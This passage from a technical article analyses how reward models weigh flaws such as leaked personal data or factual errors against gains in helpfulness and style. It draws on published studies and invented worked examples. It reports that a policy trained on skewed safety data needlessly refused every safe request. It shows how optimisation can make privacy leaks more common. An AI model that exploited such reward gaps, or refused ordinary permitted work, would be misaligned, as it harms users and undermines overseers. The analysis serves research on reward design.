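| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, per step from negative to neutral to positive | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |

Before this training, answers that violated privacy scored half a point higher than comparable answers that didn't. Afterwards, they scored 1.10 points lower. The bonus for eloquence fell by more than a third over the same training, but was still 0.81 points.

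Which gains would offset a breach, according to these coefficients, depends on whether the breach also changes the harmless label. The figure of 1.10 compares answers with the same label, but a labeller who sees a stranger's address in an answer may well mark the answer as harmful too. The total penalty is then 1.10 + 2.09, or about 3.19 points. In the table, a positive number means that an answer with the breach and the listed gains scores higher than a clean answer without those gains.

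| Gain in the answer with the breach | Points gained | Net, if only the privacy label changes | Net, if the answer also counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloquent | 0.81 | −0.28 | −2.37 |
| Helpful | 1.08 | −0.02 | −2.11 |
| Eloquent, sentiment one step up | 1.58 | +0.48 | −1.61 |
| Helpful and eloquent | 1.89 | +0.79 | −1.30 |
| Helpful, eloquent, sentiment one step up | 2.66 | +1.56 | −0.53 |
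| Helpful, eloquent, sentiment two steps up | 3.42 | +2.33 | +0.24 |

If a privacy breach changes only the privacy label, the gain from being helpful almost exactly offsets the penalty. It falls short by 0.02, which is less than the privacy coefficient's standard error of 0.03. Eloquence and a more positive tone together outweigh the penalty by about half a point, even without a gain in helpfulness. If the answer with the breach is also labelled harmful, the gains offset the combined penalty only when the clean answer is unhelpful, clumsy and negative in tone.

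Another regression in the same paper predicts which pairs the reward model gets wrong, meaning that it scores the answer the annotator rejected above the chosen one. Eloquence in the rejected answer made such errors more likely (coefficient 0.117), and a privacy breach in it made them less likely (−0.078). A breach therefore lowers the score by more than eloquence raises it, but eloquence has the larger effect on whether the reward model's ranking differs from the annotator's. The two results can differ because a ranking also depends on how close the two answers' scores were to start with.

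None of these coefficients was measured by changing one quality of an answer and scoring it again. The regression adjusts for the other labels, which makes it better than a plain comparison of averages. But length is not one of the labels, so some of the 1.08 points for helpfulness may be due to length. After training, coherent answers scored 0.38 points lower than comparable incoherent ones, and honest answers 0.17 points lower than dishonest ones. Adding a contradiction to an answer probably wouldn't raise its score. More likely, coherence overlaps so much with helpfulness and eloquence that the regression can't separate their effects, and other coefficients may have the same problem.

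The labels also vary in quality. Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabel 1% of the data. Their labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness, but for eloquence and sentiment the agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Random errors in a label usually pull its coefficient towards zero, so this reward model may reward style more than the table suggests. GPT-4 Turbo found privacy breaches in only 0.6% of chosen and 1.2% of rejected answers, and the label doesn't distinguish a surname from a full home address.

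These reward models are also small and from an earlier generation, so the ratios between their penalties and the offsetting gains shouldn't be assumed to hold for current models. The same method can be applied to current models, since it needs only scores and labels.

### Noticing a flaw and weighting it

The regression would give a coefficient of −1.10 whether the reward model took 1.10 points off for every breach or took 2.20 off for half of them and missed the rest.

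In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what LLM judges notice from how much weight they give it. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. Each judge chose the better answer in every pair. In separate calls, it reported which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, harmfulness and factual accuracy. The judges answered each attribute question twice, once with the pair in each order, which took 182.7 million calls in total. A comparison counted only if the judge gave the same result both times.

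For the main comparison, Cao and colleagues dropped two small judges that tended to pick whichever answer came second. Pairs of judges from the remaining 19 agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. In one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred A and eleven preferred B. All 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated A more insightful. The judges apparently detected the same differences but weighted them differently.

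To estimate how much each attribute mattered to a judge, the researchers predicted its overall choices from its attribute judgements:

$$\Pr(\text{judge } j \text{ prefers A}) \approx \sigma\big(b_j + \mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{d}_j\big)$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_j$ has one entry per attribute, which is +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. The weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ are the judge's fitted priorities. Each judge's weights were stable, with a split-half reliability between 0.91 and 0.99, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. Fitting all the judges on one shared set of attribute judgements lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.58, so the weights don't differ merely because the judges perceived the attributes differently.

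The list has no privacy attribute, so the closest one to a flaw penalty is harmfulness. Judges that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful. But the weight on harmfulness varied between judges about five times as much as estimation noise would explain, the widest spread of the 15 attributes for which the researchers report this comparison. Judges that chose different winners agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, so part of their disagreement was about whether there was an error and where.

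Cao and colleagues also tested how much changing only a judge's weights can bring it closer to a chosen standard. They kept each judge's attribute judgements fixed and fitted new weights to the reference labels from each source, such as human preferences. Average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Naming the important attributes in a rubric was a less direct way to change the weights. A six-item rubric raised the judge Qwen3.5-4B's agreement with the labels by 3 percentage points, but its fitted weights moved further from those that best predicted the labels.

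The 85.9% figure needs some caution because it covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. When the judges chose different winners, that was about 22% of comparisons. For harmfulness the share is nearer 6%, partly because most pairs contain nothing harmful. A judge that overlooks a subtle leak may well give inconsistent answers about it, and the comparison is then excluded. When the researchers counted single readings instead, the judges no longer agreed more often on attributes (76.5%) than on the winner (76.7%). In another check, they replaced one part of each fitted model with the same part from another judge. Replacing the attribute judgements lowered prediction accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, and replacing the weights lowered it by 2.3. Cao and colleagues point out that the two replacements weren't equally drastic, but the result is a reason not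 to conclude that weighting explains most disagreements.

The linear fit also uses only which answer is more harmful, not by how much, so a careless phrase and a bomb recipe count the same. Its weights can therefore show that harmfulness outweighs clarity plus warmth, for example, but not how large an improvement in clarity would offset a given harm. The researchers did ask the judges how large each difference was, but they didn't analyse those answers. Because the fit adds up the attributes, it also can't represent a judge that ignores warmth once an answer is harmful. Cao and colleagues name such interactions as a limit of their approach.

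### Measuring the trade-off curve

A developer can find the break-even gain directly by varying the flaw and the other quality together. The reward model scores one answer to each prompt for every combination of flaw severity and help level, with "no flaw" counted as one of the severities. Four severities and four help levels make 16 answers per prompt, or 3,200 for 200 prompts. Scoring that many takes little compute. Most of the effort goes into writing and checking the answers, since every rewrite can introduce side effects.

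The extra help must not depend on the leak. In the parcel case, the address makes the answer more useful, so adding it would increase the help and the leak together. The levels of help should come from something else, such as an explanation of what happened, then a way to get the parcel today, then a refund if that fails. Human raters should confirm that the levels differ, because the break-even gain is measured in those levels and means little if they don't.

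The scores below are invented. They stand for averages over many prompts like the parcel case.

| Flaw | Help 0 | Help 1 | Help 2 | Help 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Other customer's first name | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Home address | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Home address and door code | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Reading down a column shows the penalties. The penalty for the first name is 0.2 points at every level of helpfulness, while the penalty for the address grows from 0.6 to 0.9 points as the answer becomes more helpful.

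To find a break-even gain, start from a clean answer, say the one at level 1 with a score of 1.8, and look for the same score in a row with a flaw. In the address row, 1.8 lies between level 2 (1.6) and level 3 (1.9). Linear interpolation puts it at

$$2 + \frac{1.8 - 1.6}{1.9 - 1.6} = 2.67$$

The leaky answer therefore needs 1.67 more levels of help than the clean one to tie with it. Repeating this for each flaw and starting level gives the full set:

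| Flaw | Clean answer at level 0 | Clean answer at level 1 | Clean answer at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Home address | 0.86 | 1.67 | more than 1 |
| Home address and door code | more than 3 | more than 2 | more than 1 |

Each column is a trade-off curve showing how much extra help offsets a flaw as the flaw gets worse. The curve for level 1 starts at 0.33, rises to 1.67 and then exceeds the grid's range. The break-even gain for the first name grows from left to right, although its penalty stays the same, because each further level of help adds fewer points than the last.

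A linear summary of the same scores would be misleading. The address lowers the score by 0.75 points on average, and each level of help adds an average of 0.6 points to a clean answer, so the linear break-even gain is 1.25 levels. The true break-even gain is higher than this against a clean answer at level 1 but lower against one at level 0, where the leaky answer therefore wins more easily.

If a row never reaches the target score, its break-even gain is best recorded as a lower bound, such as "more than 2". Averaging the gains without these prompts gives too small a figure, because it leaves out the prompts where the penalty worked best. The median over all prompts avoids this as long as fewer than half of them lack a break-even point. The lowest values also matter, because they come from prompts where a small improvement is enough to put the leaky answer first.

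Noise shifts the break-even point most in flat rows, where each added level of help raises the score only a little. If the difference between two separately worded answers has a standard deviation of 0.85 points, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.085 points. This error moves the break-even point by roughly 0.14 levels in the first-name row, where a level of help adds about 0.6 points, and by 0.28 levels in the flatter part of the address row. Fitting a smooth curve to all 16 averages would reduce the error, but only if the curve has the right shape.

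### Errors crossed with style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a large published test with a similar design, but the flaws are factual and other errors instead of leaks, and the offsetting quality is style instead of help. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer is written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

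For the chat questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. For the safety questions, the wrong answer either gives harmful information or refuses a harmless request that only sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

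Each reward model compares the three versions of the right answer with the three versions of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues report how often the right answer scores higher in three groups of comparisons. In the "easy" group the right answer has the richer style, in the "normal" group the styles match, and in the "hard" group the wrong answer has the richer style. These are the results they published in 2024 for six of the models:

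| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6% | 71.6% | 50.7% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | 88.4% | 66.5% | 33.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A hard accuracy of 50% is closer to a break-even point, at which the richer style raises the score by more than the error lowers it in half of the comparisons. The Skywork model is slightly past that point. The researchers instead compare the hard results with the 50% expected from random guessing, which understates the model's ability, since it picks the right answer three times out of four when the styles match. Giving the wrong answer the richer style reduces the number of correct picks by a net 28 per 100 comparisons.

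In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gives a score of 4.48 to a correct answer, which says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score by only about 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score by 0.19, to 4.66. The penalty for the error is so small that it's doubtful whether the reward model detected it at all.

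Flaw detection varies a lot by subject. The Skywork model averages 95.7% on safety over all nine comparisons, but 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Safety pairs contrast a refusal with a full reply, which is a much larger difference than one wrong step in a calculation. *RM-R1* (2025) describes RM-Bench as the most reasoning-intensive of the three benchmarks it uses. A low overall score can therefore reflect a failure to detect mistakes as well as a bias toward formatting.

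A high hard accuracy isn't always a good sign either. SOLAR does better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so it seems to score plain, short answers higher, which helps whenever the wrong answer is the elaborate one. Cao and colleagues found something similar in 1,146 RM-Bench pairs, where style differences predicted the right answer so well that several judges agreed nearly perfectly with the labels after reweighting. The normal group is the best guide to the penalty itself because neither answer has a style advantage there.

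Running RM-Bench on a reward model gives six scores per prompt, for responses with and without an error at each of three style levels. Subtracting these scores gives the penalty for the error at each level and the gain from each step in style, which is enough to check whether the penalty depends on style. The scores can't produce a trade-off curve because the errors aren't graded by severity. The published results are percentages of correct rankings, so measuring the penalty in points requires running the test.

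To adapt RM-Bench's design to leaks, a developer would replace the single error with leaks of rising severity and the three styles with levels of helpfulness. The right and wrong answers in RM-Bench's existing safety part differ in far more than one disclosed fact, so it can't replace this test.

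## How training data and designers set the size of a penalty

A learned reward model acquires its penalty for a flaw through training on thousands of comparisons, and no one sets the size by hand. Different comparisons would have produced a different size. Revel and colleagues found in their regressions that further training turned a bonus for privacy breaches into a penalty. A developer who wants a particular penalty has to choose data that produce it, or add it separately.

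### From choices to points

In most preference datasets, annotators mark which answer they prefer but not by how much. Suppose many pairs differ only in one flaw, and annotators pick the clean answer in a share q of them. The Bradley-Terry penalty that best fits these choices is

$$p = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The penalty therefore depends on how consistently annotators reject the flaw, which can differ from how bad the flaw is. Suppose 80% of annotators notice a spelling mistake and the rest pick at random. Annotators then choose the clean answer 90% of the time, and the penalty is 2.2 points. If only 20% notice a leaked address, they choose the clean answer 60% of the time, and the penalty is 0.41 points, less than a fifth of the penalty for the spelling mistake.

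If everyone notices both flaws, the clean answer always wins and the formula has no finite solution, because a larger penalty always fits slightly better. The penalty $p$ grows more slowly as it gets larger, because each pair pushes it up in proportion to $1 - \sigma(p)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at 2 points and 0.02 at 4 points. Its final size therefore depends on the length of training and on any regularisation. A typo and a leaked door code can end up with much the same penalty if answers containing them lose the same number of comparisons.

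Asking annotators for ratings doesn't solve this if researchers then convert the ratings into comparisons. The annotators who labelled safety data for Mu and colleagues rated answers from 1 (disallowed content) to 7 (a perfect refusal). The researchers then turned these ratings into ordinary comparisons to train a reward model. In such comparisons, a six-point gap and a one-point gap produce the same label, so the size of the gap is lost unless the loss function includes it.

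The penalty for a rare flaw is also estimated imprecisely, because there are few pairs to fit it to. With n pairs and a win rate of q, the standard error of the fitted penalty is about $1/\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)}$. For 20 pairs and a 60% win rate, the estimate is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.46, which is too imprecise to establish that the penalty is above zero. Regularisation pulls such poorly supported estimates closer to zero.

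But a small amount of data can have a large effect if it is lopsided. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model data in the experiment by Mu and colleagues. Refusals appeared as the good answer three times as often as the bad one, because only a third of the safe prompts had a needless refusal among their low-ranked answers. The resulting reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, and a policy trained on it refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers then added a refusal to the low-ranked answers for every safe prompt and retrained, and the new policy no longer refused everything.

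### When the leak and the help come together

The parcel case shows why a penalty can be hard to learn even from many careful labels. The pairs below are invented, and "leak" and "help" stand for the points each adds to the score.

| First answer | Second answer | Annotators who choose the first | What the choices determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky, more helpful | Clean, plain | 57% | leak + help = +0.3 |
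| Clean, more helpful | Clean, plain | 69% | help = +0.8 |
| Leaky, plain | Clean, plain | 38% | leak = −0.5 |

If the training data contain only pairs like those in the top row, any two values for the leak and the help that add up to 0.3 fit equally well, such as −0.5 and 0.8 or −2 and 2.3. A simple linear model that starts from zero would give each +0.15, because the leak and the help always occur together and receive the same updates. A leak would then raise the score even when it helps no one, although the annotators disliked it.

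Ordinary preference data contain many pairs like those in the middle row, which separate the reward for help from the penalty for the leak. They show that help adds 0.8 points, which leaves −0.5 for the leak. However, this works only if the reward model treats the help that comes from the address like the help in other answers. If it learns "tells the customer exactly where to go" as a separate quality that only leaky answers have, the data again can't determine how much of the score comes from that quality and how much from the leak. Pairs like those in the bottom row measure the penalty directly, but they may be scarce unless someone writes them on purpose.

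### What human raters penalise

All of this takes the annotators' choices as given. Two early studies, both from 2023, tested how well those choices reflect errors.

For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. The answers were about 100 or 50 words long, and they were correct, contained minor or major factual errors, or imitated a learner of English. The researchers hand-edited answers that didn't follow the instructions. One answer with major errors, on coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga. Crowd workers, experts with at least a master's degree, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the answers in pairs.

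Wu and Aji report Elo ratings, which use the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model on a wider scale. Dividing by 174 converts them into the points used so far. The table shows how much each change lowered the rating of a correct 100-word answer.

| Raters | Several major factual errors | Grammar mistakes | Half the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Experts | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
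| GPT-4 | 3.57 | 4.09 | 2.22 |
| Claude-1 | 1.96 | 2.39 | 1.54 |

Crowd workers' ratings fell almost twice as much for a short answer as for one with about three major errors. By these ratings, a long answer with those errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time. Experts' ratings fell twice as much for the errors as for the short length, so a reward model trained on their choices would penalize errors much more heavily relative to short length. These ratios are safer to compare between human and language model judges than rating points are, because people declared more ties, which pulls their ratings closer together.

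Wu and Aji conclude that crowd workers mostly don't check facts. In its written justifications, by contrast, GPT-4 sometimes identified the factual errors but still preferred the long wrong answer to the short correct one. Its instructions asked it to consider the level of detail, so some preference for length was legitimate. The expert figures are rough because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons and agreed with the crowd workers barely more often than chance would predict.

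In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had people look for errors in answers instead of planting errors themselves. One group of crowd workers checked 900 answers for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, needless refusals and harmful content. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then predicted the ratings from the errors using a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets weak effects to zero. Refusals lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller weights.

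Harmful content got no weight, but the method can miss rare flaws, so this isn't evidence that raters tolerate harm. Hosking and colleagues expect harmfulness to matter in general, but all the error types with zero weight occurred in fewer than 1% of the answers. With the usual Lasso formula at their setting, an error found in 1% of answers gets a weight only if it lowers the rating by more than about one point on the five-point scale.

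In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell the language models to answer assertively or cautiously. They also checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and compared their labels with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't neutral, but a reward model trained on such crowd ratings would probably penalize the same mistake less in a confident answer than in a cautious one, in addition to any reward it gives for confidence itself.

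Asking raters about each flaw separately may not fully avoid this. Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither quality depends on the request. The raters' poor overall impression apparently affected how they judged individual flaws.

Current annotators often work from more detailed instructions than these crowd workers had, and current models make subtler mistakes, so the size of these effects may well differ now. Whoever writes the instructions also has to anticipate the flaw. In an experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere.

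### Do helpful reward models penalise harm less?

If helpfulness and harmlessness trade off within a single score, reward models that judge one well might judge the other worse. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 reward models and LLM judges on answers to real user prompts, with separate sets for helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the ten best overall, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B picked the more helpful answer in 82% of pairs but the more harmless one in only 69%. For Starling-RM-34B, the figures were 77% and 80%.

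Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why helpfulness and harmlessness can be hard for a reward model to learn together. The first is that the goals themselves conflict, since refusing to explain how to build a bomb is harmless but unhelpful. The second is that helpfulness favours detailed answers while harmlessness favours refusals, and a reward model that relies on such surface features may have trouble learning both.

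The negative correlation is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it looks. A model that is mediocre at one task must be strong at the other to reach the top ten, so selecting on the total tends to produce a negative correlation by itself. Across all 19 models, the pairwise accuracies for helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at about +0.7, so the better models are mostly better at both. With only ten models, the correlation of −0.57 is also not significant at the usual 5% level.

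Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of scores by type of harm may matter more for the leak in the parcel case. All six leading models in the breakdown were generally weak at ranking better answers about privacy above worse ones. RMB counts correct rankings, so it can't show whether these models fail to detect privacy breaches or penalise them too little.

### Fitting the penalty to a ranking

Designers can leave the learned reward model as it is and add penalties of their own. In the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues, a grader language model estimates the probability that each of a list of statements about the answer is true, for instance that it contains disallowed content or judgemental language. Each probability $\phi_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the sum is added to the reward model's score:

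$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by written rules. For every pair in which answer a should rank above answer b, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the better answer leads by one point. In the parcel case, the leaky answer scores 2.3 and the plain clean one 2.0, so the loss is 1.3. A penalty weight of 1.3 for leaks lowers the leaky answer to 1.0 and brings the loss to zero. But if the grader's estimated probability of a leak is only 60%, the same weight subtracts 0.78, and the clean answer leads by only 0.48. A one-point lead would then require a weight of about 2.2.

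This loss doesn't increase just because a penalty is larger than necessary. Mild weight decay limits the weights, and so do the grader's false alarms, because a large weight also lowers the scores of good answers that the grader wrongly flags.

The loss requires the better response in every pair to score at least one point higher, however bad the worse one is. An ideal refusal must score at least one point above a preachy one and at least one point above instructions for a bomb. The preachy refusal must also score at least one point above the instructions, so if all three conditions are met, the instructions score at least two points below the ideal refusal. Severity therefore affects the minimum gap only through the number of steps in the ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, which is modest for the worst flaws.

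Adding the rules separated the scores of ideal refusals, bad refusals and disallowed answers, which had overlapped, and put them in the intended order. With the largest grader, a worse answer outscored the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for requests the model should refuse flatly, 0.51% for those it should refuse gently and 1.52% for those it should fulfil. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5%, 23% and 33%, so the penalties depend heavily on how well the grader detects flaws. The rates cover only pairs that include the ideal answer, and they don't measure how far apart the scores are.

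The size of the weights also affected training. Mu and colleagues tried weights set by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for disallowed content, and the same weights multiplied by ten. After training with the small weights, 3% of refusals had the ideal style, compared with 68% for the tenfold weights and 77% for the fitted ones. Both the small and the tenfold weights generally led to more needless refusals than the fitted weights.

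Human evaluators compared the largest policies trained with fitted rules, on human safety labels, and on helpfulness alone. With fitted rules, 97.3% of answers contained nothing disallowed and 97.0% of safe requests got an answer. These figures were 100% and 84.7% with human safety labels, and 93.6% and 98.1% with helpfulness alone.

### Training on ordered severities

Training data can also encode severity directly. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation. Its score is the log-odds that the answer is safe under that policy.

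For a category such as violence, a language model lists kinds of violation, sorts them by severity and writes a series of policies. The loosest forbids only the worst kind, and each stricter one forbids more. The language model doesn't always write what the researchers want, so they test each pair of policies on real conversations. They keep a pair only if they are confident that the stricter policy catches more than 95% of what the looser one catches.

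Training then compares the scores s of the same answer under the two policies:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_{\text{loose}} - s_{\text{strict}} - m\big)$$

The margin m pushes the two scores further apart than a plain comparison would. An answer with a mild violation should score well under a loose policy and badly under a strict one, while an answer with a serious violation should score badly under both. The paper's formula reverses the two policies, probably by mistake, since it would reward an answer for breaking a stricter rule.

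Adding the ordered policies to the training raised accuracy on one test set from 58% to 76% and widened the score gap from 0.20 to 0.91. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they made these test pairs by the same procedure as the training pairs. On a separate dataset, which compares two answers for safety, accuracy rose from 66% to 77% but the gap shrank slightly, from 1.81 to 1.60, so a reward model can rank more pairs correctly without giving a larger penalty.

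Most of a penalty can also remain after a designer deletes the rule behind it from the policy. Under a strict policy, the finished model judged 84% of the answers that broke a given rule to be unsafe. Deleting the rule lowered this share by only 12.5 percentage points, whereas replacing the rule with explicit permission lowered it by 71 points.

A separate reward model scores helpfulness, so none of this determines how much a gain in helpfulness can offset a loss in safety. The designer decides that afterwards, by rescaling the safety score before combining it with the helpfulness score.

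### Weakening the gains instead

The break-even gain also rises if the other quality earns fewer points, which *DynaCF* tries to achieve for style. If removing headings, filler or a confident tone from the preferred answer changes its lead over the rejected answer a lot, it gives the pair less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss. With the published settings, a change of 0.9 points is enough to cut a pair's weight to the minimum, a tenth of normal.

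The edited answers are used only for this measurement, which sets the weights. Adding them as extra training pairs gave lower accuracy. Computing the weights only once, before training, was worse than not reweighting, probably because an untrained reward model doesn't yet rely on the features that will later mislead it.

On RM-Bench, the accuracy of a reward model with 4 billion parameters rose from 41.3% to 50.0% when the wrong answer had the richer style, and from 74.4% to 78.2% when the styles matched. The richer style therefore led to about 28 additional wrong picks per 100 comparisons, down from 33. Style still outweighs the error in many cases, and part of the improvement comes from judging errors better in general.

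*DynaCF* sets no target margin, and its benchmark results measure only how responses are ranked. It is also of little use in the parcel case, because the address raises the score by helping the customer, and it would still help her without the headings and the friendly tone.

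## What selection and training do to a fixed penalty

Whether a fixed penalty keeps a flaw out depends mainly on whether an answer can get the offsetting gain without the flaw. With fluency, it usually can. A leaky answer may outscore a clean but clumsy one because it reads better, but a clean answer that is equally fluent outscores the leaky one by the whole penalty. Even a penalty of 0.1 is enough if the candidates include such an answer.

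Helpfulness is different when the leaked fact is what helps. For a given prompt, let $B_{\text{flaw}}$ be the highest score that an answer with the flaw could reach if the reward model deducted nothing for it, and let $B_{\text{clean}}$ be the highest score that a clean answer could reach. The best clean answer ranks first if the penalty p satisfies

$$p > B_{\text{flaw}} - B_{\text{clean}}$$

In the parcel case, the leaky answer would score 2.8 without the penalty. If the best clean answer is the plain explanation at 2.0, the penalty must exceed 0.8 for the clean answer to score higher, so the actual penalty of 0.5 is too small. If the shop can offer a discount, the clean answer rises to 2.5 and the penalty need only exceed 0.3, so 0.5 is enough. If the courier can deliver the parcel today, a clean answer also reaches 2.8, and any penalty is enough.

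Tests that add a leak to finished answers measure only the left-hand side of this condition. They hold helpfulness fixed, so they can't show how much more helpful the leak could make an answer, or how close an answer without the leak could come to being as helpful.

### Finding the clean answer

Best-of-n sampling can only pick from answers the language model has written. Suppose 5% of its answers to the parcel prompt leak the useful address and score 2.3, 2% are clean and just as helpful and score 2.8, and the rest are plain and score 2.0. The user gets a leaky answer if at least one of the n candidates leaks and none is both clean and fully helpful, which has probability $0.98^n - 0.93^n$. If no clean answer can be that helpful, those 2% are plain too, and the probability is $1 - 0.95^n$.

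| Candidates (n) | Leak rate if 2% are clean and fully helpful | Leak rate if none are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 17% | 19% |
| 16 | 41% | 56% |
| 64 | 26% | 96% |
| 256 | 0.6% | almost 100% |

The two columns look much the same at first. Leaky answers are more common than clean, helpful ones, so a small search usually finds a leaky answer first, and only a larger search reliably finds a clean, helpful one. A developer who stopped at 16 candidates would conclude that selection makes leaks more common, although the penalty is large enough to prevent them at 256.

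### Training with a KL term

Reinforcement learning with a KL term has a known optimum, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. For one prompt, the policy π maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to its probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, gives

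$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If every leaky answer gains g points in help and loses p to the penalty, while every clean answer gets the plain score, dividing the total probability of the leaky answers by that of the clean ones gives

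$$\frac{P^*(\text{leak})}{P^*(\text{clean})} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{leak})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{clean})}\; e^{(g-p)/\beta}$$

A starting leak rate of 5% gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. In the parcel case, g is 0.8 and p is 0.5. At β = 0.1 the exponential is $e^3$, about 20, so the odds rise to 1.06 and the leak rate to 51%. The table also shows results for two larger penalties.

| β | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.8 | Penalty 1.1 |
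|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 5% | 0.01% |

The sign of g − p determines whether training makes leaks more or less common, and β determines by how much. Lowering β weakens the KL term, which makes leaks rarer if the penalty is large enough and more common if it is even slightly too small. With a penalty of 0.75, which falls just short, the leak rate is 13% at β = 0.05 and 89% at β = 0.01. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point for rewards that only distinguish valid from invalid outputs: when β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the starting model.

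These values of β depend on the reward model's scale. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a penalty that allowed a few leaks under one reward model may allow many under another that ranks every answer the same way.

Without a KL term, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this concentration to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL term counteracts but doesn't remove. If a leak has a net gain of 0.3, training with a KL term still shifts the model towards leaking, but more slowly.

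The result changes again if the starting policy writes some clean answers that are fully helpful. With the same 2% as before, the leak rate rises to about 10% at β = 0.2 but falls to 1.6% at β = 0.1. If only one answer in a billion is both clean and fully helpful, leaky answers still outnumber such answers by more than 2,000 to one at β = 0.05. In practice, training might never reinforce such an answer, because it uses only answers that the policy writes.

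### Why the average penalty misleads

Leaks differ in how much they help, and the exponential gives the most helpful ones far more influence than an average does. When scores vary, the odds formula becomes

$$\frac{P^*(\text{leak})}{P^*(\text{clean})} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{leak})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{clean})}\cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{leak}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{clean}\right]}$$

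where both averages are over the starting policy's answers.

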